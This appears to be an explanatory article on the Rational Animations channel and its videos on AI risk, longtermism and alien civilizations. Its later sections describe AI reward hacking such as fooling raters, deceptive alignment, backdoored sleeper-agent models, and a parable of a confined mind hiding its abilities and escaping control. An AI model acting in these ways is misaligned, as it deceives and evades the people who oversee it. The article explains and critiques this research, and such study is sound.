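# "Writer" and Rational Animations: explaining AI risk through animated video

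## How Writer started Rational Animations, and its first videos on the far future (2021–2022)

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that makes animated videos about artificial intelligence, reasoning and the long-term future. Its co-founder and head scriptwriter posts as "Writer" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. On LessWrong, Writer uses the title "head writer and helmsman" of the channel. A later notice seeking board members gives Writer's name as Emanuele Ascani.

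Three terms recur throughout the channel's work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A misaligned AI pursues something else. Extinction risk is the chance that an event, here the arrival of very capable AI, ends the human species. In 2021 and 2022 the channel mostly approached these ideas through the broader question of how large the human future could be and what might cut it short.

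### The founding and the first complaints

Writer and Michela Biancini started the channel in February 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations* (2021), posted on both forums around 30 May, Writer said the channel aimed to make high-quality animations about effective altruism and rationality (the study of how to think and decide well), bring those ideas to a broader audience, and raise money for charities. Writer also hoped to turn good LessWrong articles into videos. The pseudonym comes from writing the scripts, though Writer also did everything else except the animation and graphics. Writer had a small EA grant to cover the first months.

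In the same post, Writer promised never to urge viewers to join LessWrong, and to stop posting direct links to either forum if the channel became big. The channel would still credit the authors it drew on. Writer feared an "Eternal September", an old internet term for a flood of newcomers that swamps a community's habits. The promise was slightly odd for an outreach project, since it meant spreading a community's ideas while keeping the audience away from the community. By June 2023 Writer had settled on sending the most interested viewers to the channel's own Discord server instead.

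Some readers were still uneasy. One disliked publicly pairing effective altruism with rationality because they thought rationality attracted hostility, citing a Reddit board devoted to mocking the community, a wider dislike of ideas with a Silicon Valley feel, and the quarrel between the *New York Times* and the blogger Scott Alexander. Writer replied that the most unreasonable critics should not decide what the channel said, and that it would stand on "its own legs" rather than rely on either name. In a footnote, Writer partly withdrew this, saying it was too early to tell.

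Another reader raised a harder problem, quoting a warning by Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that broad outreach is hard to reverse, because a wrong message stays around for years and damages later efforts. The reader urged Writer to show scripts to people inside and outside the movement before production. Writer thanked the reader and changed the titles of the first two animated videos, a small change that did not address the difficulty of reversing a wrong message.

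A few weeks later, after the channel's video on longtermism drew similar comments, Writer also made new thumbnails without the clickbait feel, removed every mention of EA from the channel description, and decided to link the channel to EA and LessWrong as little as possible for the time being. Writer explained that it would be easier to concentrate on improving with less risk of doing public-relations damage, and expected to loosen the rule later for the sake of impact.

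### How scripts get tested

Writer often posts a video to the forums with its full script underneath, so readers can dispute particular sentences. Other people wrote some of the scripts. Writer's EA Forum page, for example, lists A.G.G. Liu as the poster of a script on extreme poverty and Jackson Wagner as the poster of one on charter cities.

This kind of review caught two errors in the longtermism script, but the video still contains them. The narrator says the philosopher Toby Ord puts the probability of human extinction at 16%. Ord's estimate of one in six covers only this century, and it is for existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. One commenter noticed the missing century, and Writer added a clarification to the YouTube description. The clarification still referred only to extinction, so another commenter drafted a correct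 version and Writer pasted it in. The script in the forum post kept the old sentence, and anyone who watches the video without opening the description gets the wrong claim.

Writer concluded from this that scripts needed more readers before production, and considered posting drafts in advance. A year later, before production of the video adapting Holden Karnofsky's essays, Karnofsky reviewed the script, and the researcher whose forecast it explains wrote several paragraphs of it. It is unclear whether the 2021 comments caused this change.

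In 2022 Writer also ran a scriptwriting contest. It offered $5,000 for a script of at most 2,500 words on a topic relevant to the long-term future, plus an animated video of the script by a team of nine and possibly a job. Writer's list of what makes a good script began with a source for every claim. The contest could have up to four winners or none. A commenter pointed out that good writers had little reason to enter on those terms, given how small the prize was relative to the animation budget. Writer shared the concern about expected income, explained that animation costs far more than writing, and said the channel would later like to hire more scriptwriters and at least one fact-checker. Writer left the prizes unchanged but removed the deadline. At last count, the contest had produced one winner and one smaller bonus prize.

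On 26 October 2023, Writer tried a different method and offered to pay for criticism of a draft. Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost were writing a comic science-fiction series in which AI goes wrong in various ways, and Writer promised $500 for feedback that forced a rewrite of at least two episodes, $100 for a substantial improvement, and $25 for a minor one. In one of the detailed replies, a reader doubted a scene in which a user wants a troll's comments stopped and the AI commandeers a military drone and kills the troll. By then ordinary chatbots seemed likely to install a comment filter instead, and the reader worried that the joke would fall flat. None of the titles of Writer's LessWrong posts up to July 2025 announces an episode of the series, so it is hard to tell what the offer achieved.

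### Longtermism and the cost of delay

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Writer's fifth animated video was about longtermism and came out in the summer of 2021, between 1 June and the aliens video of 22 September. Writer wrote the script, and Robert Miles, who has his own YouTube channel on AI safety, narrated it. The video centers on a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

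Bostrom supposes that ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has something like ten trillion stars, so it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it then costs about 100 trillion potential lives. (That figure works if a life lasts a billion seconds, or about 32 years. With 80-year lives it is nearer 40 trillion, which changes nothing in the argument.)

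Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should maximize safety rather than the pace of technology, even though delay loses part of the future, because extinction loses all of it. According to the video, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much as bringing technology forward by ten million years. The script does not derive this figure, and a commenter had to pause the video to work it out. If civilization reaches full size fairly quickly and then lasts a billion years, one percent of its expected value is ten million years' worth. The figure rises or falls with how long civilization lasts.

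The main objection is that nearly all the lives in this sum belong to people who will exist only if someone brings them about. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, failing to create them wrongs nobody. Writer raises this view in the script and says that under it, safety and speed have "a similar impact" and one should balance the two. Commenters found the passage too quick, and one noted that it ignored how tractable or neglected each kind of work is.

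If only people alive today count, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced technology would have saved all of them, reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of roughly 16 months, rather than ten million years. Safety still matters a great deal, since extinction would kill everyone alive, but the case for treating speed as almost irrelevant no longer holds without the astronomical numbers of future people. Several commenters also thought those numbers were a poor way to teach newcomers, who suspect a trick when they hear such large figures.

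### Grabby aliens

Bostrom's calculation assumes that no other civilization has claimed the supercluster. Writer's next big subject, covered in two videos posted on 22 September and 9 November 2021, was a theory that aliens already control much of the universe. The theory comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author, Robin Hanson, is an economist at George Mason University. In this theory, "grabby" aliens expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and die out only if other grabby aliens displace them.

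The theory starts from a puzzle about timing. Life may have to pass n "hard steps" to reach our level, such as the first self-replicating molecule or the first complex cell, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step by time t grows in proportion to t, and the chance of completing n in a row grows as tⁿ. With n = 6, the chance of finishing by half of the available time is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the chance of finishing by the end. So among planets that succeed, 63 in 64 do so in the second half of that time, and nearly half in the last tenth.

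Under the same law, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If planets around such stars can support advanced life, nearly all of it should appear far in the future, which would make humanity extremely early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

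Grabby aliens remove the puzzle by setting a deadline. Once they fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space, so anyone who looks out at an empty sky must have come early. The model needs three numbers:

- **The exponent n**, which comes from the history of the Earth.
- **A timescale k.** The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, as long as no other has got there already. Hanson and colleagues estimate k by treating today's date as a typical birth date for such a civilization.
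- **The expansion speed s**, which they infer from the empty sky. Slow aliens would show up as huge altered regions. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever get to see them coming.

If a planet completes all n hard steps in time, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. That length is the planet's window divided by n + 1. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which gives n = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives n = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues chose 6 as a cautious middle value. Writer uses the same figures in the scripts but mistakenly calls the remaining 1.1 billion years a potential hard step. It can't be one, because it lies in the future and depends on the Sun. This error puzzled a LessWrong reader.

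Hanson and colleagues use these three numbers to simulate the universe many times. They estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of its volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We should expect even one other quiet civilization ever to arise in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations becomes grabby. Finding alien radio messages would therefore be bad news about our own prospects. Writer explained this well, and ended by sharing a gut feeling that grabby aliens have "a decent chance" of being real.

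The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that humanity is a typical draw from a list of civilizations. One could instead treat a person as a typical draw from everyone who ever lives. If grabby aliens fill the universe, nearly all of those people may live in the aliens' civilizations, which would make someone alive on Earth today more unusual than if there were no such aliens. Commenters raised this objection under Writer's first video post. Hanson replied there that humans are bound to be odd in some respects and that no theory can explain every oddity. That is reasonable, but he did not explain why earliness among civilizations is the oddity that needs explaining, and the whole inference depends on that choice.

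Tristan Cook, who rebuilt the model with other assumptions, challenged the claim that humans are early. In a simple version, he assumed equal numbers of planets with lifetimes of 5 and 100 billion years, gave every number of hard steps (n) the same prior weight, and updated on the fact that humans appeared after 4.5 billion years. The result overwhelmingly favoured n = 1. If so, there are few hard steps, humans are not early, and aliens aren't needed to explain when we appeared. Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this only restates the original condition that, without a deadline, one has to accept either few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets. He also objected that Cook's main starting assumptions favoured short planet lifetimes, with a median near 10 billion years, while the actual median is about 5,000 billion.

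Hanson's reply makes the argument hold, but its conclusion becomes conditional. He grants that a very low n, or a very low limit on habitable lifetimes, would also explain when we appeared. Writer is firmer, calling the required values "unreasonably restrictive" in the script, but also acknowledges there that it is an open question whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

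### The most important century

AI became central to the channel's videos in the summer of 2022. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued in *The "most important century" blog post series* that advanced AI could speed up science enough to make this the most important century ever for humanity. The channel's version, *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* (2022), appeared on the forums on 24 July under the title *The most important century* (2022). Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher behind its central forecast, contributed several paragraphs, and Writer made light edits and additions.

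Barnett's argument begins with economic growth, which has sped up over thousands of years, even though 2–4% a year feels normal now. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that the long record fits a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The script describes a pile of gold that doubles after twelve hours, then after six, then three, and becomes infinite at midnight. In 2020, David Roodman fitted such a curve to the world economy, and it reached infinity at around 2047. Output can't actually become infinite, because physical resources are limited. Even growth of 2% a year can't last on a cosmic timescale, since it would multiply output by about 10⁷⁰ in 8,200 years.

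In simple growth models, growth speeds up because more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Growth stopped speeding up when this loop broke in the twentieth century, as richer societies began to have fewer children. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Barnett then imagines a machine that copies people, including their memories and skills. A society that could copy its best scientists would restore the loop. Such a machine is unlikely, but an AI that can do research would have the same effect, because anyone with enough computers could run more copies of it.

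To forecast the date, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model able to automate research, using the human brain as a rough guide to the model's size, and then projected when someone could afford it. She arrived at a 50% chance by 2052. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2061 for machines that beat human workers at every task, but 2136 when the question was about automating all jobs. Barnett reports both figures, and the gap between them suggests that the survey is weak evidence.

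By December 2026, the AI part of the video's argument looks stronger than it did when the video came out. Barnett's script lists proving new theorems and doing scientific research among the abilities of a fully general AI. AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) recounts in "The Mathocalypse". In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. This automation is only partial, but it came about 25 years before Cotra's middle date.

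The explosion in growth has not happened. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...", found output per hour rising at an ordinary rate. Barnett could still be right, because the loop closes only when AI can do nearly all of the work, and until then slow human steps such as experiments and construction may hold it back. But the link from automated research to runaway growth remains a prediction of economic models.

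Even if transformative AI is coming this century, the title's claim that this century is the most important needs a further argument, as a reader of Karnofsky's essays pointed out. If several more revolutions of the same size come before a stable galactic civilization, ours could be one important century among many.

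## Animating Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and rationalist parables (2022–2024)

The videos on longtermism, aliens and the most important century explained arguments directly. Rational Animations also animated stories and essays that many LessWrong readers already knew, usually keeping the original words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, wrote five of these texts in 2007 and 2008. The channel also animated one parable by the blogger Scott Alexander and one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

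### Choosing and adapting the texts

In November 2022, Writer asked forum readers in *What videos should Rational Animations make?* to name a goal and then suggest the videos that would best serve it. The channel was using a rougher method at the time. Writer kept a big spreadsheet with guesses about each video's impact and popularity and, if someone else had written the text, how easy it would be to adapt. The team later began drafting a list of AI safety topics to prioritize, because some topics build on others.

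Writer tries to change the originals as little as possible. One example is *The Parable of the Dagger*, released on 29 July 2023. In Yudkowsky's story, a king gives a jester two inscribed boxes, one containing a key and the other a dagger. The jester works out from the inscriptions which box must hold the key, opens it and finds the dagger. The king had written the inscriptions, and nothing required them to be true.

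Writer (2023) explained in *The Parable of the Dagger* that the film drops tags such as "said" and "replied" because the pictures make them redundant. It keeps "cried the jester in horror" so that viewers will realize the story exists in print, though Writer wasn't sure this was the right choice. The only real addition is a short ending without narration, included because the film "would be way too sad without it". The film doesn't explain the logic puzzle, so anyone who watches only once has to take the jester's reasoning on trust. Writer advised watching it once straight through and again with pauses. At the end, the film points viewers to a website that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, in keeping with Writer's early promise not to send crowds to LessWrong.

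Writer also looked for new material. After meeting Yudkowsky at a conference, Writer invited him to the team's private Discord server to "dump some thoughts" that the scriptwriters could condense. Writer then told MIRI's communications lead that the channel could probably animate any short, polished piece MIRI produced, and made the same offer to every AI safety organization. In March 2024, Writer advertised animation and writing services on LessWrong.

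### Clever minds with other goals

Rational Animations made films of two of Yudkowsky's texts, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* and *The Power of Intelligence*, before September 2023, without changing the words. Writer says that together they make "a very basic case" for alignment.

The first, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, is about a species that cares above all about putting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members fight wars over which sizes are correct and never manage to state the rule, though an attentive viewer can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers. Some of them expect any sufficiently clever machine to build correct heaps on its own. This looks silly from outside, since being clever doesn't make anyone care about prime heaps, and Yudkowsky wants the viewer to notice that expecting a clever AI to adopt human morality is the same mistake. The underlying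 idea, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In the video's forum post, people who already understood the story were asked not to spoil it.

*The Power of Intelligence* argues that humans came to dominate the planet through intelligence, despite being physically weak. Writer reported reacting more emotionally to this film than to any other the channel had made. In a pinned comment, Writer went further than either text, saying that humanity has "a high chance" of not surviving human-level AI unless it solves alignment, and that researchers couldn't reliably make an AI pursue even a goal as simple as maximizing paperclips. The stories make it easy to see that a powerful mind with strange goals is possible and would be dangerous, but they don't address whether the usual ways of training AI tend to produce one.

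### The Outcome Pump

A machine that doesn't automatically share human values would have to be told what we want, and Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that this is much harder than it looks. Rational Animations released its film of the essay on 27 September 2023. Writer changed some of the text with Yudkowsky's approval, mainly because the essay refers to other essays that viewers wouldn't know.

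The essay imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user assigns each possible outcome a probability of resetting time. An outcome's final probability is then proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that time does not reset. If a fair coin has a 99% chance of causing a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. The Pump has no mind and doesn't understand English.

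Now suppose your elderly mother is in a burning building and you can't reach her because you use a wheelchair. You hold her photo up to the Pump's scanners and make resets less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the center.

For example, suppose the chance of a firefighter carrying her out is ordinarily 1 in 100, and the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000. If the extra distance makes the explosion 10,000 times as likely as the rescue to survive the reset, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue overall.

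The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers gave any future in which you press it a reset probability of nearly 1. The button is an unreliable safeguard because the same rule allows futures in which you are unable to press it. In the story, a burning beam falls and kills you as you reach for the button.

You could add a condition that the building must not explode, but then your mother might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. If you ask for her to be alive, she may come out horribly burned. If you also ask for her to be healthy, she may still be traumatized. Yudkowsky adds that it would be fine if the family dog died fetching help, though better if it didn't, and that it's less clear what to say if saving her meant the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a piece by Bach. Each condition rules out only one bad outcome that you happened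 to think of. People normally don't need to list these conditions, because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building.

Yudkowsky grants that a finite description could capture every judgment you would make, since your brain is finite. The description would still be very long, and he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

That conclusion depends on how strong the Pump is. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the user makes every outcome with the mother outside only ten times as likely to survive a reset. The chance of an ordinary rescue rises from 1% to about 9%, and the explosion remains a thousand times less likely than that. A weak Pump is fairly safe with a crude wish, though it often fails to save her. The danger comes from combining a crude wish with a very strong search for whatever satisfies it.

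### Do language models answer the argument?

Many viewers will notice that chatbots don't behave like the Outcome Pump. A chatbot asked how to get a relative out of a fire won't recommend an explosion. Matthew Barnett made a careful version of this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on 5 October 2023, eight days after the film came out.

Barnett, who had also written for the channel, addresses what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that can score any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form people can use. He does not say MIRI predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. Understanding alone wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI could understand human values and still lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what users meant, and Barnett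 expected its successors to be able to judge outcomes well enough to serve as the function. In his view, the complexity of human values mostly shows that an AI has to learn them, because nobody could write them all down.

MIRI's answer is that an AI could come to understand exactly what its makers intended and still pursue the flawed goal they gave it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made this point in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his own essay saying that it concerns the complexity of what people need an AI to want, and was never about what an AI could predict or understand.

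Barnett and Yudkowsky then argued in the comments. Yudkowsky said that even a perfect judge of outcomes wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at what the judge is judging. If the judge is a person pressing a button, the AI might find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works just as well. Barnett replied that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use simpler AI tools to monitor powerful ones. He also insisted that he was claiming only that one part of the problem had become easier, and that the difficulty of another part didn't rebut this.

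Another commenter questioned how much the complexity of values matters to MIRI's larger argument. If human values take N bits to describe, a random choice among descriptions of that length has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of being right, which is hopeless even at 100 bits. So if developers have no control over an AI's goals, simple human values would be almost as far out of reach as complex ones, and the difficulty would lie in getting any control.

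Writer thought MIRI's first replies had misread Barnett, but took one objection seriously. People train language models partly by rewarding answers they approve of, and approval is only a proxy for what they value. A strong optimizer could exploit the difference. If a model misjudges one plan in a million, the errors hardly matter in a conversation, but a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand misjudged ones and favor any that score too highly. The burning building example has the same problem, with the mother's distance as the score. Writer still thought that a better-aligned model might one day provide a good enough score, and ended up "maybe somewhat" more optimistic.

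Barnett is right about ordinary requests. His objection is also stronger against Rational Animations' film *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) than against Yudkowsky's essay, because the essay's central example contains no AI. The film's description applies the story to AI. According to the description, humanity has no idea how to make AIs follow complex goals that track human values. That claim is too strong if it covers everyday use of language models, which mostly do follow such goals. Writer also introduced the film as the start of a series on "outer alignment", the problem of choosing the right objective for an AI. Yudkowsky later rejected that reading of his essay, pointing out that someone else had invented the term years after he wrote it.

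### A message from slow aliens

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* assumes that a very powerful optimizer already exists. "That Alien Message", whose film adaptation came out on 7 September 2024, is about how an optimizer could become that powerful while its makers kept it confined.

The film is set in a world where people are cleverer than we are. Stars begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, and after about six weeks people have received about four million bits, which form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. Physicists work out that the pictures show a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth picture they can predict nearly all of what comes next. After a thousand years, it is clear that tentacled beings are trying to teach humanity the word "rock".

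The humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the aliens' computer. Afraid that the aliens might switch it off, they hide how clever they are. The aliens teach them to reply and decide to connect them to the alien internet. There the humans study alien physics and biology, then send emails that appear to come from one alien to another to get someone to make proteins that assemble into tiny machines they control. By then a million years have passed for the humans and less than three hours for the aliens, or about a century per alien second, and the humans win within another three alien days.

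In the film based on Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us, though the script never mentions AI. Arthur Frost wrote the script, and Yudkowsky reviewed it. Frost changed much more than Writer usually allows. In the original, gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 and children learn calculus in sixth grade, while the film just calls people "a fair bit smarter". Frost also added jokes, twice announcing a foolish human reaction and then taking it back.

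He also leaves out Yudkowsky's boldest claim, that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, the essay's lesson is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible. The film uses this idea mostly to set up the escape.

The script's claim about evidence is correct, though limited. One bit can at most halve the number of possibilities, so 30 perfectly informative bits can pick one hypothesis out of a billion. The first four pictures contain about 16 million bits. Even if most of those bits are redundant, the pictures could in principle single out a short set of physical laws.

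Finding those laws is hard because there are about 10⁹⁰ possible descriptions just 300 bits long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a reasoner needs good guesses about where to look. LessWrong readers argued about this in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion of a Cornell program that found physical laws in data. One commenter objected that the researchers had done much of the work by telling the program to look for conserved quantities. A reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, agreed that the program did not support his claim about superintelligence and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Another commenter thought that a machine far better than humans at easy inferences should still raise our estimate of what a superintelligence could do with hard ones. That seems fair, but it leaves the size of the increase open.

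Some facts aren't in the data. The film's humans infer that the aliens probably evolved asexually and occasionally swap brain material. A reader on the EA Forum called this ridiculous, because many kinds of creature could pick up a rock in the same way. The laws of physics allow many evolutionary histories, and more thinking won't reveal which one happened. The argument doesn't require an AI to deduce human biology from a video of a rock, because a real AI can learn it from textbooks. The film's humans also get their most useful knowledge from the alien internet.

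The same reader's other objections are stronger. The film's humans have a whole universe in which to think and run experiments, while an AI has only the computers people give it. Humanity as a whole may have more computing power than the AI until the AI has taken over part of the world. An AI also arrives after many weaker ones, whose failures could put people on guard, whereas the aliens seem never to have dealt with anything like their simulated humans. Finally, the film's humans fear death and want to escape, which viewers readily accept because they would feel the same, but whether an AI would want anything similar is one of the main points in dispute.

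Another reader defended the film as a reasonable way to see why a misaligned AI far beyond human ability would be an existential problem. A third thought nobody should reason from analogies, because people who do so carry around "a little bag of stories" and pick whichever most resembles the present. The story memorably puts newcomers in the AI's position, from which the slow, trusting aliens look easy to fool. But Yudkowsky and Frost chose the century-per-second speed difference and made the aliens careless, so the outcome is no evidence about real systems. A viewer who wants to know how likely such an escape is has to look at actual AI systems and the people guarding them.

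### Cooperation and trust

When MIRI's communications lead asked where to start with the channel, Writer picked *The Goddess of Everything Else*, a film from 13 July 2023. The story, by Alexander (2015), begins with the Goddess of Cancer ordering single cells to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, offers them beauty and cooperation, but they can't disobey Cancer. So she tells them they will multiply and conquer better if they work together, and they join into bodies. When Cancer sets the new creatures against each other, her rival repeats the trick on a larger scale.

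Alexander's point in the story behind Rational Animations' *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2023) is that ruthless competition can produce cooperation, and eventually art and love, because cooperators often win. The idea is hopeful, but cooperation spreads this way only where cooperators benefit, and in a fable they can benefit every time. Liv Boeree voices both goddesses in the film, which impressed one LessWrong reader enough to consider replacing a twelve-year-old profile picture with the goddess. The video's description also links to Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", a much darker essay about competition destroying what people value, which shows a side of his thinking that viewers won't get from the film alone.

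Ngo's *The King and the Golem* (2023) is closer to the daily work of AI safety. It won the $1,500 first prize in a contest for AI fables, and the judges described it in *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* as a story about trust in people, tools and beliefs. Rational Animations released its film on 8 November 2024, cutting only some dialogue tags from the story. A king orders his craftsmen to build a golem that obeys instructions. For a year he and his people watch it work and record each mistake so that someone can fix it. Eventually months go by without a mistake, but the king still doesn't know whether he can trust the golem.

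The king has good reason to hesitate. If the golem carries out 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, he can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of tasks like those. He learns much less about how it would act in a situation unlike the tests, such as its first chance to take the throne. A golem that was waiting for that chance would have the same perfect record. One reader saw a different problem, that the king can't trust his own judgment, in which case even a perfect golem wouldn't help him.

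## Explaining misaligned AI and how it could cause extinction (2023–2026)

A golem with a perfect record could still fail the first time its situation changes. Starting in December 2023, Rational Animations explained how similar failures happen in real AI systems. In 2025, it released two videos on how such failures could lead to human extinction.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Specification gaming happens when an AI satisfies the literal goal people gave it but defeats the goal's purpose. The channel released a video about it on 1 December 2023 as a sequel to its film about the Outcome Pump. The video draws on *Specification gaming* (2020), an article by Google DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues.

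In the video's first example, researchers wanted an agent to put a red LEGO block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face whenever the agent wasn't touching the block. Stacking the red block on the blue one raises that face to the height of one block, but so does turning the red block upside down on the table, and the agent did that instead. Anyone watching can see this mistake and rewrite the reward, but the danger comes from systems whose mistakes people can't see or can't undo in time.

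Having people judge the results has limits, because they can be fooled. The video also shows an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead fooled its raters by learning to hold its hand between the ball and the camera. A video from 6 July 2025 covers the harder version of this problem, called scalable oversight, in which AI output takes too long to check or is too advanced for people to judge. One way to study it is "sandwiching", where non-experts use an AI that knows more than they do, and experts then check how well they did.

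Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. A video from 14 January 2025 explains this problem, called goal misgeneralization. Its main example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple game about collecting a coin while dodging obstacles. During training, the agent always started at the left end of the level and the coin was always at the right end. Afterward, it got the coin almost every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right end, still dodging obstacles expertly.

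The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor the first. Placing the coin at random during training fixes the problem, but someone must first notice that the two goals can differ. A video from November 2025 draws a similar lesson about testing AI from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was reading the questioner's body language and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

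The January video then describes a much more speculative case, in which scientists have a perfect reward for a very powerful AI. Before it has fully learned the intended goal, the AI becomes clever enough to realize that misbehaving in training will bring a penalty. It behaves well until the scientists deploy it, and then overthrows humanity. This is called deceptive alignment. CoinRun is only limited evidence for it, because the CoinRun agent hid nothing and just kept doing what had worked. A deceptive AI would need a lasting goal of its own, a way to tell when it is in training, and a plan to behave differently once deployed.

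An August 2025 video, mainly by John Burden, covers an experiment closer to that case. Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", AI models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then do something harmful. They found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. The researchers had deliberately trained it in, so the experiment does not show how often such behavior would arise by itself.

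Alongside the goal misgeneralization video, Writer apologized for making too few technical videos about AI safety in 2024. Only four of the eight videos the channel had released that year were about AI safety. Two of those were stories, and the other two covered older papers. Writer, who had planned to cover newer research as well, blamed slow production and said the team was changing its process to make more videos on the same budget.

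### GPT-2 and the reversed reward

One of the 2024 videos, *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, is about a real accident at OpenAI in 2019. Jai wrote the script, and Writer reworked parts of it. OpenAI's own account of the accident is a single paragraph in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The rest of the paper explains the method.

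The researchers wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second network, called a reward model, learned from these choices to score text. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write text that scored highly.

A model trained only on the score can start writing nonsense that scores well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for text that the original GPT-2 would have been unlikely to write. The full reward was r − βK, where r is the score, K measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

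Then someone reorganizing the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, because the model would now earn reward for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out for the drift while leaving the score upside down. Some invented numbers, with β = 0.1, show the effect:

| Continuation | Score r | Drift K | Intended reward (r − 0.1K) | Whole reward reversed (−r + 0.1K) | Penalty reversed too (−r − 0.1K) |
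|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and fluent | 1 | 2 | **0.8** | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | **2.5** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | **7** | −5 |

The people rating the text were told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit. With the score reversed, explicit text scored highest, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

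Jai gets the mechanism right but is less precise about the rest. Jai first states as fact that a researcher made a typo, but later calls a deleted minus sign only "plausible". Ziegler and colleagues mention a code refactor, but don't say that anyone made the change just before going home for the night. Jai also presents the project as an attempt to give GPT-2 human values after it had proved willing to plan crimes and spread hatred. The actual tasks were only to write cheerful or vivid prose and to summarize articles.

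At the end, the narrator stresses that OpenAI had kept humans in the loop "as a failsafe" and that this didn't help. But those humans could only rate text, not stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them a way to stop it, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory halt the production line. So the accident is better evidence that people should be able to stop training than that human oversight is useless.

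Forum readers disagreed about whether the story worked. One liked it for connecting the theory of misalignment to a real event. Another pointed out that the only harm was some annoyed content moderators, and a third thought the YouTube comments showed that viewers had missed the message. Writer found those comments "okayish", but admitted to being used to worse ones.

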